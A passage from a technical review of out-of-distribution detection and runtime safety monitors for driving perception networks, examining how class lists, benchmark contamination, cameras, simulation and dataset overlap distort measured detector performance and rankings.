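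MetaSeg found 77.3% of the tractors. Most of the tractors it missed stood in fields or behind other vehicles. It also flagged 16.2% of the road blocks, nearly all of them motorway fences, and almost nothing from classes common in Cityscapes, such as pedestrians. On average it flagged 0.82 segments per A2D2 image, compared with 0.06 per Cityscapes test image.

Whether that increase is good depends on the class list. An alarm on a motorway fence counts as a discovery under A2D2's full list. Under the seven-category mapping, the fence belongs to the familiar category "construction", so an evaluator who used the mapping to define unknown objects would count the same alarm as false. If the monitor's task is to catch errors, the alarm is correct whenever the network has segmented the fence badly, regardless of the class list. A description of an experiment on A2D2 is therefore incomplete without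 the class mapping.

### Known objects in the OOD test set

An OOD test set may contain objects from known classes. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unknown objects and 5% of known ones. If 20% of the objects labelled unknown in the test set belong to known classes, the measured detection rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%. A weaker detector that flags 50% of unknown objects and the same 5% of known ones would measure 41%. The mislabelled objects therefore lower both rates and shrink the gap between the detectors from 40 points to 32.

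Two groups have audited the most common benchmark for OOD object detection, which dates from 2022. Researchers using this benchmark train an object detector on either BDD100K or Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes. They then run the detector on photographs from COCO and OpenImages and count every box it draws as an unknown object. This is valid only if the photographs contain no objects from the classes the detector was trained on.

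Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, checked the 1,852 OpenImages photographs with a network that recognises over 500 classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 of the photographs (5.6%). These objects made up 13.77% of the BDD100K network's detections and 12.75% of the Pascal VOC network's.

The share of detections is higher than the share of images, probably because object detection networks draw boxes mainly around things that resemble their own classes. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) report in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a standard network trained on BDD100K drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. A few images with cars or people can therefore supply many of the boxes used to compute the metric.

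Wu and colleagues also measured the effect on FPR95, using the version whose threshold accepts 95% of known objects. The contaminated images raised it by 5.58 percentage points for BDD100K and 9.85 for Pascal VOC. These figures are based on an automatic count that includes the checking network's mistakes. The same 220 objects also count as known for both datasets, which is odd because the two class lists differ.

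Montoya and colleagues inspected the benchmark's images by hand and found 106 with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. Many of these objects had no label of their own. In the pictures of dining tables, for example, the annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food.

The number of images left in an OOD set depends on how strictly one reads the class names. Montoya and colleagues treat a hand or a face as a person, and because BDD100K has a "pedestrian" class, they removed every image with people from its OOD sets. They removed nothing else for BDD100K, although Wu and colleagues show an image from the benchmark that contains a car. A network trained on street scenes may never have seen a close-up of a hand, so such an image could reasonably stay in the OOD set. The cleaned sets hold 1,873 COCO and 1,695 OpenImages photographs. *Towards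 Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) gives 1,880 for the COCO set before the clean-up, so the inspection apparently removed only seven photographs from it.

Studies of the same dataset can use different known classes. That 2024 paper uses ten BDD100K classes, including traffic lights and traffic signs, while *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (2022) uses eight and leaves these two out. A photograph of a traffic light therefore contaminates the set of unknown objects in the first study but is a valid unknown object in the second.

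Contamination should also limit the highest possible AUROC. If 13.77% of the "unknown" boxes scored exactly like known ones, a detector that separated the rest perfectly would reach only 0.8623 + 0.1377 × 0.5, or about 0.93. Yet *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports 0.951 and 0.975 for BDD100K on the benchmark's two OOD sets. The paper's network may draw fewer boxes around known objects, or the automatic count may be too high. Or a car in a web photograph may look so different from one filmed through a windscreen that the detector scores it as unknown.

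Lee and colleagues warn of this last effect. The known and unknown images come from different datasets, so a detector can tell them apart without recognising any object. They propose checking boxes that contain no object, for which the AUROC should be 0.5. They also cite an analysis in which VOS, the method introduced with the benchmark, lost most of its advantage once known and unknown objects both came from COCO. Contamination lowers the measured performance and the difference between datasets raises it, so a single AUROC can't show how much each contributes.

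Even with known objects removed from the test images, measured performance depends on which unknown objects remain. Montoya and colleagues divided the cleaned images for Pascal VOC into "near" classes, which resemble a known class as zebras resemble horses, and "far" classes, which do not. With the same network, a softmax-based detector had an AUROC of 0.738 on the near COCO images and 0.773 on the far ones. For OpenImages the values were 0.705 and 0.754. The Mahalanobis distance scored lower on all four sets but also did better on the far classes, with 0.598 and 0.649 on COCO.

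The problem also occurs in image classification. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a manual check of 400 random images from each of the most common OOD sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over half of the images in two sets, Places and Species, showed known classes, compared with 2.5% in the cleanest set.

Known objects can contaminate training data in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to find unknown objects by using an image generator to replace cars and other known objects with unusual ones, such as penguins. In 1,307 cases the generator drew another car, which would have entered the training data as an unknown object. Restoring these cars raised the network's average precision for cars (the area under its precision-recall curve) from 51.0% to 54.7%.

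### Void pixels and unlabelled objects

Segmentation datasets also contain pixels that belong to none of the listed classes, which annotators mark as void. Evaluators can count or ignore these pixels, and this choice alone changes the result. Suppose an image has 900 labelled and 100 void pixels, and the monitor accepts 810 labelled pixels and 40 void ones. Pixel coverage is 90% if the evaluator counts only labelled pixels and 85% if they count the whole image. Henriksson and colleagues define coverage first as a share of the labelled pixels and later in the same paper as a share of the full image.

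Void pixels matter even more for unknown objects. An annotator who works with the Cityscapes list would have to mark a mattress as void. If the evaluator ignores void pixels, the monitor gets no credit for flagging the mattress and no penalty for missing it. If the evaluator treats the whole image as familiar, flagging the mattress counts as a false alarm. Objects from the 11 Cityscapes classes outside the benchmark could reasonably count as either familiar or unknown, because they appear in the training images but a network trained on the 19 benchmark classes has no output for them.

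In object detection, the equivalent is an unlabelled object in a familiar image. Using another automatic count, Wu and colleagues estimate that 1,652 of the 10,000 BDD100K test images (16.5%) contain at least one object outside the known classes. They count 8,129 such objects and 185,945 known ones. If the network mistakes one of the unknown objects for a car and the out-of-distribution detector correctly flags it, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm.

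This can also shift the threshold. A threshold that passes 95% of these 194,074 objects rejects about 9,700. In the worst case, the network draws a box around every unlabelled object and the detector gives all of them the highest scores. They would then make up 84% of the rejections, and the threshold would reject only 0.8% of the known objects instead of 5%, so more unknown objects would pass the monitor. The real effect must be smaller, since the network misses many of the unlabelled objects.

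ImageNet's labels have similar gaps. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cites a relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in which 2,597 fitted none of the 1,000 classes.

### Rare classes

The number of examples matters most for detectors that fit a distribution to each class. Henriksson and colleagues took up to 10,000 pixels of a class from one image, so a class that appears in only five images could supply 50,000 pixels. Those pixels may show only five objects, so a covariance matrix estimated from them may represent the class poorly, even though 50,000 pixels seems like plenty for a 19 × 19 matrix.

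Suppose these objects are five similar trains, and the network's probability for "train" has a standard deviation of 0.02 across their pixels, whereas it would be 0.08 across trains in general. A new train with a probability 0.12 below the mean then has a distance of 6 in that dimension instead of 1.5, and the monitor may reject an ordinary train. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating one covariance matrix for all classes together, but the detector then no longer accounts for some classes varying more than others.

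Rare classes also make average IoU unstable. If the IoU of one of the 19 classes falls from 80% to 20%, the average falls by 3.2 points, even if that class fills only a thousandth of the pixels. In the four-dataset study, DeepLab-MobileNet's average IoU was 5.56 points lower on the 362 Israeli images than on the American ones. A loss of 53 points in each of two classes could explain the whole difference, but the paper doesn't report IoU per class, so readers can't check whether this happened.

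The extreme case is a class without any labels, such as "rider" in A2D2. If the other 18 classes average 65%, an evaluator who counts "rider" as zero reports an average of 61.6%, while one who leaves it out reports 65% for the same predictions.

Rarity is easy to confuse with other causes, though. When Ilyas and colleagues added synthetic unknown objects to the training images, average precision fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, both rare, but by only 1.2 for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians. It fell by only 0.7 points for buses, although they were also rare. The researchers attribute this to not having replaced any buses with unknown objects.

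### Why labels cannot explain the result on BDD100K

The results on BDD100K are the main evidence that class lists do not fully explain the decline in performance. All three networks in the four-dataset study did worst on BDD100K, even though its class list matches the benchmark's and has no finer street labels to merge. Conflicting class lists may explain part of the result on A2D2, but not the larger decline on BDD100K.

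Labelling rules and rare classes could still affect the measured performance. Two datasets can both list "bicycle" and "rider" but draw the boundary between these classes differently, which comparing class names wouldn't reveal. Researchers could relabel a sample of BDD100K images by the Cityscapes rules and score the same predictions against both sets of labels. The difference between the two scores would measure the effect of the labelling rules, since the network, the monitor and the images would be the same.

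## How do cameras, places, weather and simulation change the measured performance?

Differences in the images might explain the decline on BDD100K, which the class lists do not. A new camera, city or type of weather can change a detector's scores without making the road more dangerous. This can lower the measured performance by causing alarms on harmless streets, or raise it if the OOD test images happen to come from an unfamiliar camera.

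### How a different camera can pass for novelty

Each camera gives its images a characteristic lens distortion, sharpness, colour balance and noise, and each city has its own road markings, buildings and trees. The training data does not indicate which of these features matter for driving, so a detector may respond to any of them.

A detector could also separate Cityscapes from KITTI-360 by image shape alone. Cityscapes images are twice as wide as they are high, while KITTI-360 images are almost four times as wide as they are high. If researchers squeeze both into a square, a round traffic sign becomes an ellipse whose width is 50% of its height in Cityscapes and 27% in KITTI-360. None of the studies below measures the effect of shape separately.

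Suppose a test compares Cityscapes images of known objects with web photographs of unknown objects. Detector A responds only to unknown objects, and detector B responds only to unfamiliar cameras.

| | Familiar camera | Unfamiliar camera |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects | Neither raises an alarm | Only B raises an alarm |
| Unknown objects | Only A raises an alarm | Both raise an alarm |

The test covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so both detectors reach an AUROC of 1. If an engineer chose B, the monitor would miss the mattress and would raise constant alarms once the manufacturer changed the camera. Lee and colleagues check for this kind of shortcut using boxes that contain no object.

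### Cityscapes and Vistas

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a separate network to find OOD pixels. They labelled every pixel of a driving dataset as familiar and every pixel of ILSVRC, a collection of over a million ImageNet photographs, as OOD. Even a car in an ILSVRC photograph therefore counted as OOD, and the network learned to tell the datasets apart. They trained on square crops from both sources, which removed image shape as a clue but left the other differences between the datasets.

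One version of the detector learned what familiar pixels look like from the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Another learned this from the 18,000 training images of Vistas, a street dataset with far more variety in places, weather, times of day and cameras.

| Familiar training data | Test images | Pixels flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Vistas | Cityscapes | 0.01% |
| Vistas | Pascal VOC photographs without Cityscapes classes | 99.99% |
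| Cityscapes | Vistas | 93.76% |

The paper's caption calls these percentages "pixel accuracy", but the column heading and the text show that they are the share of pixels flagged. The 93.76% is therefore a poor result, because the Cityscapes version flagged nearly all the pixels in an ordinary driving dataset. Swapping the training and test data changed the share flagged from almost none to almost all, so the result for a dataset pair can't be used to predict the result for the same pair in reverse.

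Bevandić and colleagues blame the use of a single type of camera for all the Cityscapes images. Vistas also has six times as many images and more varied places and weather, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the camera was responsible. In an experiment that better isolates the camera's effect, they pasted familiar objects into Cityscapes images and measured how well each version detected them. A good detector should score low, because the objects are not novel. The Cityscapes version had an average precision of 2.15% for objects from other Cityscapes images but 45.48% for objects from Vistas. The Vistas version reached only 9.14% on the same Vistas objects. Since pasting alone had little effect, the Cityscapes version must have responded to differences in how the Vistas objects looked, caused by the camera or perhaps the lighting.

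The researchers also tested on WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes with a few unrelated images, such as indoor scenes. The version trained on Cityscapes classified all the test images as OOD and had an average precision of 32.11%, against 89.23% for the version trained on Vistas. Adding 70 WildDash images to the Cityscapes training data raised the average precision to 96.24%. This suggests that Cityscapes had too little variety rather than too few images, although the 70 images came from the same collection as the test images.

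Some of these rejections may have been justified. A segmentation network that the researchers trained on Cityscapes had an average IoU of 70.1% on new Cityscapes images but only 23.6% on WildDash. Many alarms on WildDash would therefore be correct for a monitor meant to catch errors. The paper gives no such segmentation result for Vistas, so it is unclear how many alarms there were unnecessary.

### The β-variational autoencoder

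Groups at Vanderbilt University and Nanyang Technological University tested one basic monitor design on both real and simulated images. Sundar and colleagues (2020) used nuScenes. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) applied a revised version to CARLA and nuImages in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

A variational autoencoder compresses an image x into a small set of latent variables z and rebuilds the image from them. It represents each latent variable as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training maximises

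E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0,1))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the latent distributions are from a standard normal distribution. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. With a larger β, storing information adds a larger penalty, so the network tends to concentrate it in a few variables. Ideally, each of these variables then follows a single factor, such as brightness. Researchers call this disentanglement.

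The KL divergence also serves as the OOD score. For one latent variable it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If σ = 0.5, an image with μ = 2 scores 2.3 and an image with μ = 3 scores 4.8. Sundar and colleagues used a threshold of 4.0 to separate day from night. At that threshold, the monitor would accept the first image and flag the second.

### Results on nuScenes

Sundar and colleagues used nuScenes' written scene descriptions to form partitions, which are groups of images sorted by one factor while the others vary freely. For time of day, they trained the network on day images only and then ran it on a validation set of day and night images. They computed each latent variable's average score on both sets and chose the variable whose average differed most, which was number 6 of 30. They set the threshold so that most training images scored below it and most validation images above it.

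The night images in the final test were new, but the researchers had already used other night images to choose the variable and the threshold. The test therefore shows only that the method can detect a change they expected.

The table gives the results on real images from both studies.

| Test | Familiar images | OOD images | Familiar images flagged | OOD images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, time of day | Day | Night | 1% | 95% |
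| nuScenes, traffic | Light traffic, no pedestrians | Heavy traffic with pedestrians | 10% | 74% |
| nuScenes, pedestrians | Same as for traffic | Same as for traffic | 0% | 100% |
| nuImages | Traffic and pedestrians | Traffic or pedestrians, not both | 0 of 30 | 65 of 70 |

The false-alarm rates on nuScenes are suspiciously low. The time-of-day threshold was at the 75th percentile of the training scores, so a quarter of the training images exceeded it, but only 1% of the familiar test images did. A random sample of 100 day images would almost never produce such a gap. The traffic detector has a similar gap (30% of training images against 10% of familiar test images), as does the pedestrian detector (8% against 0%). A likely reason is that the familiar test images came from the "same scene", in the paper's words. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds, so 100 images from one scene would show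 much the same street, and another street could cause far more false alarms.

The perfect result for pedestrians is also hard to interpret. None of the networks successfully reconstructed pedestrians, which suggests that the latent variables held little information about them. The OOD images showed heavy traffic and came from several scenes, so the detector may have responded to cars or to the change of scene.

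The traffic test is also harder to repeat because the paper gives two conflicting settings for it. The text describes a network with five latent variables, but the results table lists one with 30. The chosen variable was number 15, so only 30 can be right. The researchers report that the method became unreliable in scenes with a varied background, even with 100 latent variables.

### Results in the CARLA simulator

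For the 2021 study, Ramakrishna and colleagues generated eight training scenes of 750 images each, with rain and brightness between 0% and 50%. Three scenes formed a partition for rain (5%, 40% and 50%), and three others formed a partition for brightness (9%, 25% and 40%).

The new version needed no OOD images to select its latent variables. The researchers measured how much each variable's KL divergence changed from one image to the next and averaged these changes over each scene. For each partition, they then selected the four variables whose averages varied most between scenes. Variable 2 was the most sensitive to rain and variable 25 to brightness, but both variables appeared in both lists, so the separation was incomplete. The detector averaged the scores of the five variables in the two lists. It then combined the scores of successive images using conformal prediction and a martingale,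 a running measure of evidence that the images have changed.

To choose β and the number of latent variables, the researchers used the mutual information gap. For each factor, it takes the two variables that hold the most information about that factor and divides the difference between them by the factor's total information. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation. The best network reached only 0.0018, so there was almost no disentanglement by this measure. The choice of settings still made a large difference to the results:

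| How the researchers chose the settings | β | Latent variables | F1 score | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or Bayesian search for the largest information gap | 1.4 | 30 | 96.98% | 96% |
| Random search for the largest information gap | 1.5 | 40 | 80.75% | 35% |
| Bayesian search using the training objective | 1.0 | 30 | 95.83% | 63% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Minimum sensitivity is the lower of the detector's recall for heavy rain and its recall for high brightness. Minimum sensitivity fell from 96% to 35% even though the images and the design stayed the same, a larger change than many studies report between datasets. In the third row, an ordinary variational autoencoder (β = 1) came within about a point of the best F1 score.

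The paper's formulas for precision and recall are swapped. This doesn't affect the F1 score, but it may affect the minimum sensitivity. If the researchers used the printed formula for recall, the 96% is the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of OOD images that the monitor caught.

The test scenes also varied little. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second for 20 seconds, so the 260 images in each scene covered 10 metres of road. In three of the five scenes, rain, brightness or both rose above the training range after two seconds, to between 60% and 75%. The tests therefore don't show how the monitor responds to rain just above that range, such as 51%.

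Another scene kept rain and brightness within the training range but used a new road, and the detector raised an alarm almost immediately. The study counts this as a success because the road was unfamiliar. In a real car, the same behaviour would cause alarms on many harmless streets. The other detectors in the comparison also raised alarms on this road, so the problem is not specific to this design. The paper is unclear about which roads were familiar. It lists roads 1 to 3 as the training range but describes training scenes only on roads 1 and 2. The test scene meant to be familiar used road 3. If road 3 was new, the detector accepted one unfamiliar road and rejected another.

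### Results on nuImages

On nuImages, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a new network on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians. They tested it on 30 familiar images from a sunny street in Singapore and on 70 images from a similar street that had either traffic or pedestrians, but not both. The detector flagged none of the familiar images and 65 of the other 70. It missed the first five because its score builds up over several images.

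The two tests reversed which kind of street was familiar, so this is not a direct repeat of the nuScenes study, although it looks like one. In 2020 the quiet street was familiar and the busy one was OOD, whereas in 2021 the busy street was familiar and the OOD images lacked something found in it. A street can therefore be unfamiliar to this network because it has no pedestrians, which is hardly dangerous.

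Each test set was also a single sequence, so the experiment compared only two stretches of road, and any difference between them could have triggered the alarms. The paper describes the OOD sequence inconsistently, first giving traffic in most of its images as within the training range and later as mostly zero. The researchers call the results preliminary.

### Why simulated factors vary independently

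In a simulator, researchers can change the rain level while keeping everything else the same. Ramakrishna and colleagues raised it from 40% to 60% without changing the road, the clouds or the angle of the sun. Real rain usually brings clouds, dimmer light, a reflective road and fewer pedestrians. Sundar and colleagues note that disentanglement requires independent factors, which real datasets may not have. If rain and dim light always occur together, a network can fit the images without storing them in separate variables.

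Correlated factors can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a latent variable responds only to dark clouds, and a simulated test has dark clouds in half of its rainy images and half of its dry ones. A detector based on this variable flags 50% of each group, so it is useless for detecting rain. If 24 of 25 rainy images in a real dataset have dark clouds, but only 25 of 75 dry ones do, the same detector flags 96% of the rainy images and 33% of the dry ones, and seems to detect rain fairly well. It would raise more false alarms in a drier region with more dark clouds.

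Simulation therefore helps show what a detector responds to, but a good simulated result may not hold on real roads. When Ramakrishna and colleagues moved to nuImages, they found few similar scenes that differed in only one factor, and none in which a factor changed gradually. The labels were coarse, the sequences had gaps, and shadows, reflections and trees affected the latent variables. They had to search for short sequences that suited the method, so the nuImages result comes from unusually favourable real data.

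### Lidar scans with inserted and real objects

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and records each scan as a cloud of points. To test whether a detector can find unknown objects, researchers can insert such objects into existing scans or look for scans that already contain them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) inserted objects into scans from KITTI, an older German driving dataset. They adjusted the intensity (the strength of the reflected light) of each object's points to match KITTI. They did not remove the points behind each object, which a real object would have hidden from the sensor.

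Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that a detector could recognize the inserted objects by their unrealistic intensities and missing shadows. They instead used unmodified nuScenes scans and treated nine rare classes as unknown, including animals, debris and strollers. To keep these classes unfamiliar, they removed every training scene that contained one, about 35% of the training data.

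Both studies tested a softmax-based detector and a normalizing flow. The flow is a density-based detector that converts the network's internal features into a simple distribution, so their probability is easy to compute. On the inserted objects, the flow had the highest AUROC, 0.903, just ahead of the softmax-based detector at 0.900. On the unmodified scans, the softmax-based detector reached 0.889, but the flow had the lowest AUROC, 0.670.

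The flow's result failed to repeat, but the cause is unclear because the studies used different datasets, unknown objects and object detection networks, and Kösel and colleagues built their own version of the flow. Their version's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.134 over five training runs, so it was unstable even on one dataset.

Some inserted objects came from KITTI itself, so the 2022 results by source partly test the objection. The table shows the AUROC for each source.

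| Source of the inserted objects | Softmax | Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.883 |
| KITTI objects left out of the usual evaluation | 0.956 | 0.858 | 0.863 |
| KITTI background objects mistaken for pedestrians | 0.828 | 0.917 | 0.725 |
| Unusual vehicles from Waymo, another driving dataset | 0.832 | 0.854 | 0.883 |

All three detectors did best on the CARLA objects, though the Mahalanobis distance did only negligibly better on them than on the Waymo objects. A test with simulated objects alone would therefore have overstated how well the detectors find unknown objects in general. Simulation may not be the reason, because the kinds of object also differed between sources. If coming from outside KITTI made objects easier to detect, the detectors should do better on both the CARLA and Waymo objects than on the KITTI ones, but only the Mahalanobis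 distance shows this pattern. Missing shadows affected all four groups, so the table can't show how much they mattered.

Camera images provide more direct evidence that inserted objects can be too easy to detect. Bevandić and colleagues trained another version of their detector on Vistas images with pasted objects. Its average precision was 78.58% for animals pasted into Vistas images, but only 25.61% for animals that were really in the scene. The animals had to fill at least 1% of the image in the first test and 0.7% in the second, so size probably explains only part of the gap. The same detector also reached 19.74% for familiar objects copied to a new position in the same image, so it was partly detecting the pasting itself. Only eight images contained real animals, so the 25.61% is very uncertain.

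Unmodified scans avoid these artefacts but give researchers less control over the unknown objects. Kösel and colleagues counted 4,513 unknown objects in the nuScenes validation set, of which 3,332 belonged to one class, objects that people push or pull. Only 37 were animals, so a detector could fail on every animal and still score well overall.

### When training and test images show the same streets

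Test results can also be too good because the familiar images show streets from the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this problem in online mapping, where a network draws a map of the road from the car's sensor data. The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets often show the same places in their training, validation and test sets. When the researchers put different places in each set, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best became doubtful.

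OOD detection is a different task, so the size of that drop may not carry over, but a similar effect is likely. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of ordinary images from streets in its training data and 20% of ordinary images from new streets. If 80% of the ordinary test images show training streets, the measured false-alarm rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. On a second dataset, where every street is new, the rate rises to 20%. The monitor would have the same false-alarm rate on new streets in the first city, so the increase does not mean that the second dataset is unusually difficult.

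The overlap can also raise the AUROC, because test images from training streets get lower OOD scores and are easier to separate from the OOD images. If the OOD images come from new streets, a detector that responds only to the street can appear to detect night or heavy traffic.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, requires datasets to be sufficiently independent. Abbaspour and colleagues give two common violations: splitting consecutive video frames between training and test sets, and taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather and traffic. They also describe a method that finds overlaps by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. Other researchers tested this method on the driving datasets KITTI and Cirrus. It can find near-identical frames, but it would probably miss the same street filmed from the opposite direction or at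 night.

Location data allow a more reliable split. Researchers could compare the monitor's scores on ordinary images from training streets and from new streets in the same city. The difference would show how much the overlap improves the result, but not the effect of a new camera, because all the images would come from the same camera.

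## Does the best detector on one dataset stay the best on another?

An engineer choosing between detectors needs their ranking to hold on other datasets. Henriksson and colleagues found that the ranking of segmentation networks reversed between datasets, but they used only one detector, so their study can't show whether detector rankings reverse too. Much of the evidence on detectors comes from small images unrelated to driving.

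### Sixteen dataset pairs

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art*, took their familiar images from three datasets: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. Their OOD images came from the other two of these datasets and from four more, including a set of celebrity faces. After leaving out pairs with many shared classes, they had 16 dataset pairs. They applied all the detectors below to the same trained networks:

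- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the simplest softmax-based detector and relies only on the largest class probability.
- ODIN divides the network's raw class scores, called logits, by a large number before computing the softmax.
- The Mahalanobis detector works on the network's last internal layer and uses one covariance matrix for all classes.

The table shows how often one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

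| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 pairs | 3 of 16 pairs |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 7 of 16 pairs |
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 pairs |

Even with all the training images, the best detector could depend on which dataset of a pair was familiar. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.897 and ODIN 0.856. With the roles swapped, ODIN did better, with 0.785 to Mahalanobis's 0.753.

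Counting wins can also be misleading because it ignores their size. ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but its average AUROC was only about 0.001 higher, mainly because it did much worse at telling faces from CIFAR-10 images. With a tenth of the training images, Mahalanobis lost to ODIN on 13 pairs, but two of its three wins were large. When house numbers were the OOD images, it led by 0.897 to 0.555 for CIFAR-10 and by 0.823 to 0.528 for CIFAR-100. An engineer who expected similar inputs would be right to choose Mahalanobis despite its fewer wins.

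Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis to its covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. They also tested their own detector, POD, which averages ordinary distances to 20 training images per class and needs no such matrix. POD beat Mahalanobis on 4 pairs with all the data and on 10 with a tenth of it, which supports their explanation. But POD also fell behind ODIN, from 12 wins to 3, just as Mahalanobis did, so the matrix can't be the only reason ODIN overtook the distance-based detectors. The networks had also become much worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, and this may have damaged the distances more than the softmax outputs.

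Tuning can also reverse the ranking. ODIN and Mahalanobis can both make a small, calculated change to each image before scoring it, and the best size of that change depends on the OOD images. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, Mahalanobis led by 0.881 to 0.812 without tuning, but ODIN led by 0.962 to 0.943 when the researchers chose the best settings for that pair of datasets. Because they tuned and tested on the same pair, the tuned scores are the best either detector could have reached and don't predict performance on new data.

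### Two toy datasets

To test whether such reversals are caused by implementation details, Tajwar and colleagues built two two-dimensional datasets, each with two familiar classes and a group of OOD points. The softmax detector uses a linear classifier, which separates the familiar classes with a straight line and is more confident about points farther from that line. The distance detector uses the distance to the nearest training point as its OOD score.

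In the first dataset, the familiar classes lie around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A line halfway between the two classes passes through (−6, −6). Each class centre is 5.7 from this line, while the centre of the OOD group is 17.7 from it, beyond the second class. The classifier therefore assigns the OOD points to the second class with more confidence than it has in any familiar point. The softmax detector gives every OOD point a lower OOD score than every familiar point, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance detector has an AUROC of 100%, because the OOD points are about 12 from the nearest class, whereas familiar test points lie close to training points.

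The second dataset reverses the result:

1. One familiar class consists of nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other consists of 15 points on a ring around (8, 8). The OOD points lie around (0, 0), between the two classes.
2. A line halfway between the closest parts of the two classes passes near (2.7, 2.7). The OOD points are typically about 3.8 from it, and the nearest familiar points about 5. The classifier is least confident about the OOD points, so the softmax detector has an AUROC of 100%.
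3. The OOD points are only about 1.1 from the centre of the six outliers. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.7 apart in the first class and 1.0 in the second, and only half of all familiar points serve as training data, so the nearest training point is often farther away than that.
4. Many familiar ring points therefore get a higher OOD score than the OOD points, and the distance detector has an AUROC of 32.5%, which is worse than guessing.

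The 32.5% AUROC depends on using the nearest training point. If the detector averages the distances to each class and takes the lower average, the six outliers lose most of their influence and the AUROC rises to 100%. But in the tests with a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, averaging did better on only three of the five OOD datasets, and using the nearest training image did better on the other two.

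The toy datasets show that either type of detector can win, but not how often each wins on real images. With all the training data, the distance-based detector, Mahalanobis, beat MSP on 14 of the 16 real pairs, so distance was a reasonable but not a safe first choice.

### Altered driving images and traffic signs

Results were more consistent in a driving benchmark presented at the AST software-testing conference in April 2026, which compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real images. Distance-based detectors had the best overall performance on all datasets and in all OOD scenarios, closely followed by density-based ones. Detectors based on reconstruction or on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, varied more.

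However, the OOD images were driving images altered by three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks (small changes calculated to make a network fail). They still showed the same streets, objects and camera views. The detectors' order therefore held across kinds of alteration, which is useful for a monitor meant to detect fog or tampering, but this doesn't show that it would hold for an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, or a new city. The four families also don't include softmax-based detectors, so the benchmark doesn't repeat the comparison in which Tajwar and colleagues found reversals. The lidar studies in the previous section did compare the two types, and the density-based normalizing flow went from first place to last.

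Even when datasets are made by altering the same images, the ranking of detectors can change. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets, many of them made from German traffic signs. The monitors were ALOOC, which rebuilds the image; outside-the-box, which checks whether the network's internal values stay within the range seen in training; and ODIN. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one no better than guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. German traffic signs are the familiar images in every row.

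| OOD images | ALOOC | Outside-the-box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| German signs with heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs with dense fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German signs after an adversarial attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

ALOOC was by far the best monitor in snow and the worst in fog. ODIN came first most often across all 79 datasets, but there was no statistically significant difference between the three monitors.

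Unlike an AUROC, these figures depend on each monitor's fixed threshold. In the test with Belgian signs, ODIN flagged 99% of the familiar German signs, so a poor threshold may have hidden a useful score. The classifier was also very small, with about 100,000 parameters. The results are therefore better evidence that rankings can change than that any of these monitors is bad.

### Unknown objects on real roads

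Road-anomaly benchmarks test detectors on street scenes containing unusual objects. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan score individual pixels. OoDIS uses images from both but scores whole objects, and it treats SegmentMeIfYouCan's two parts, RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly, as separate test sets.

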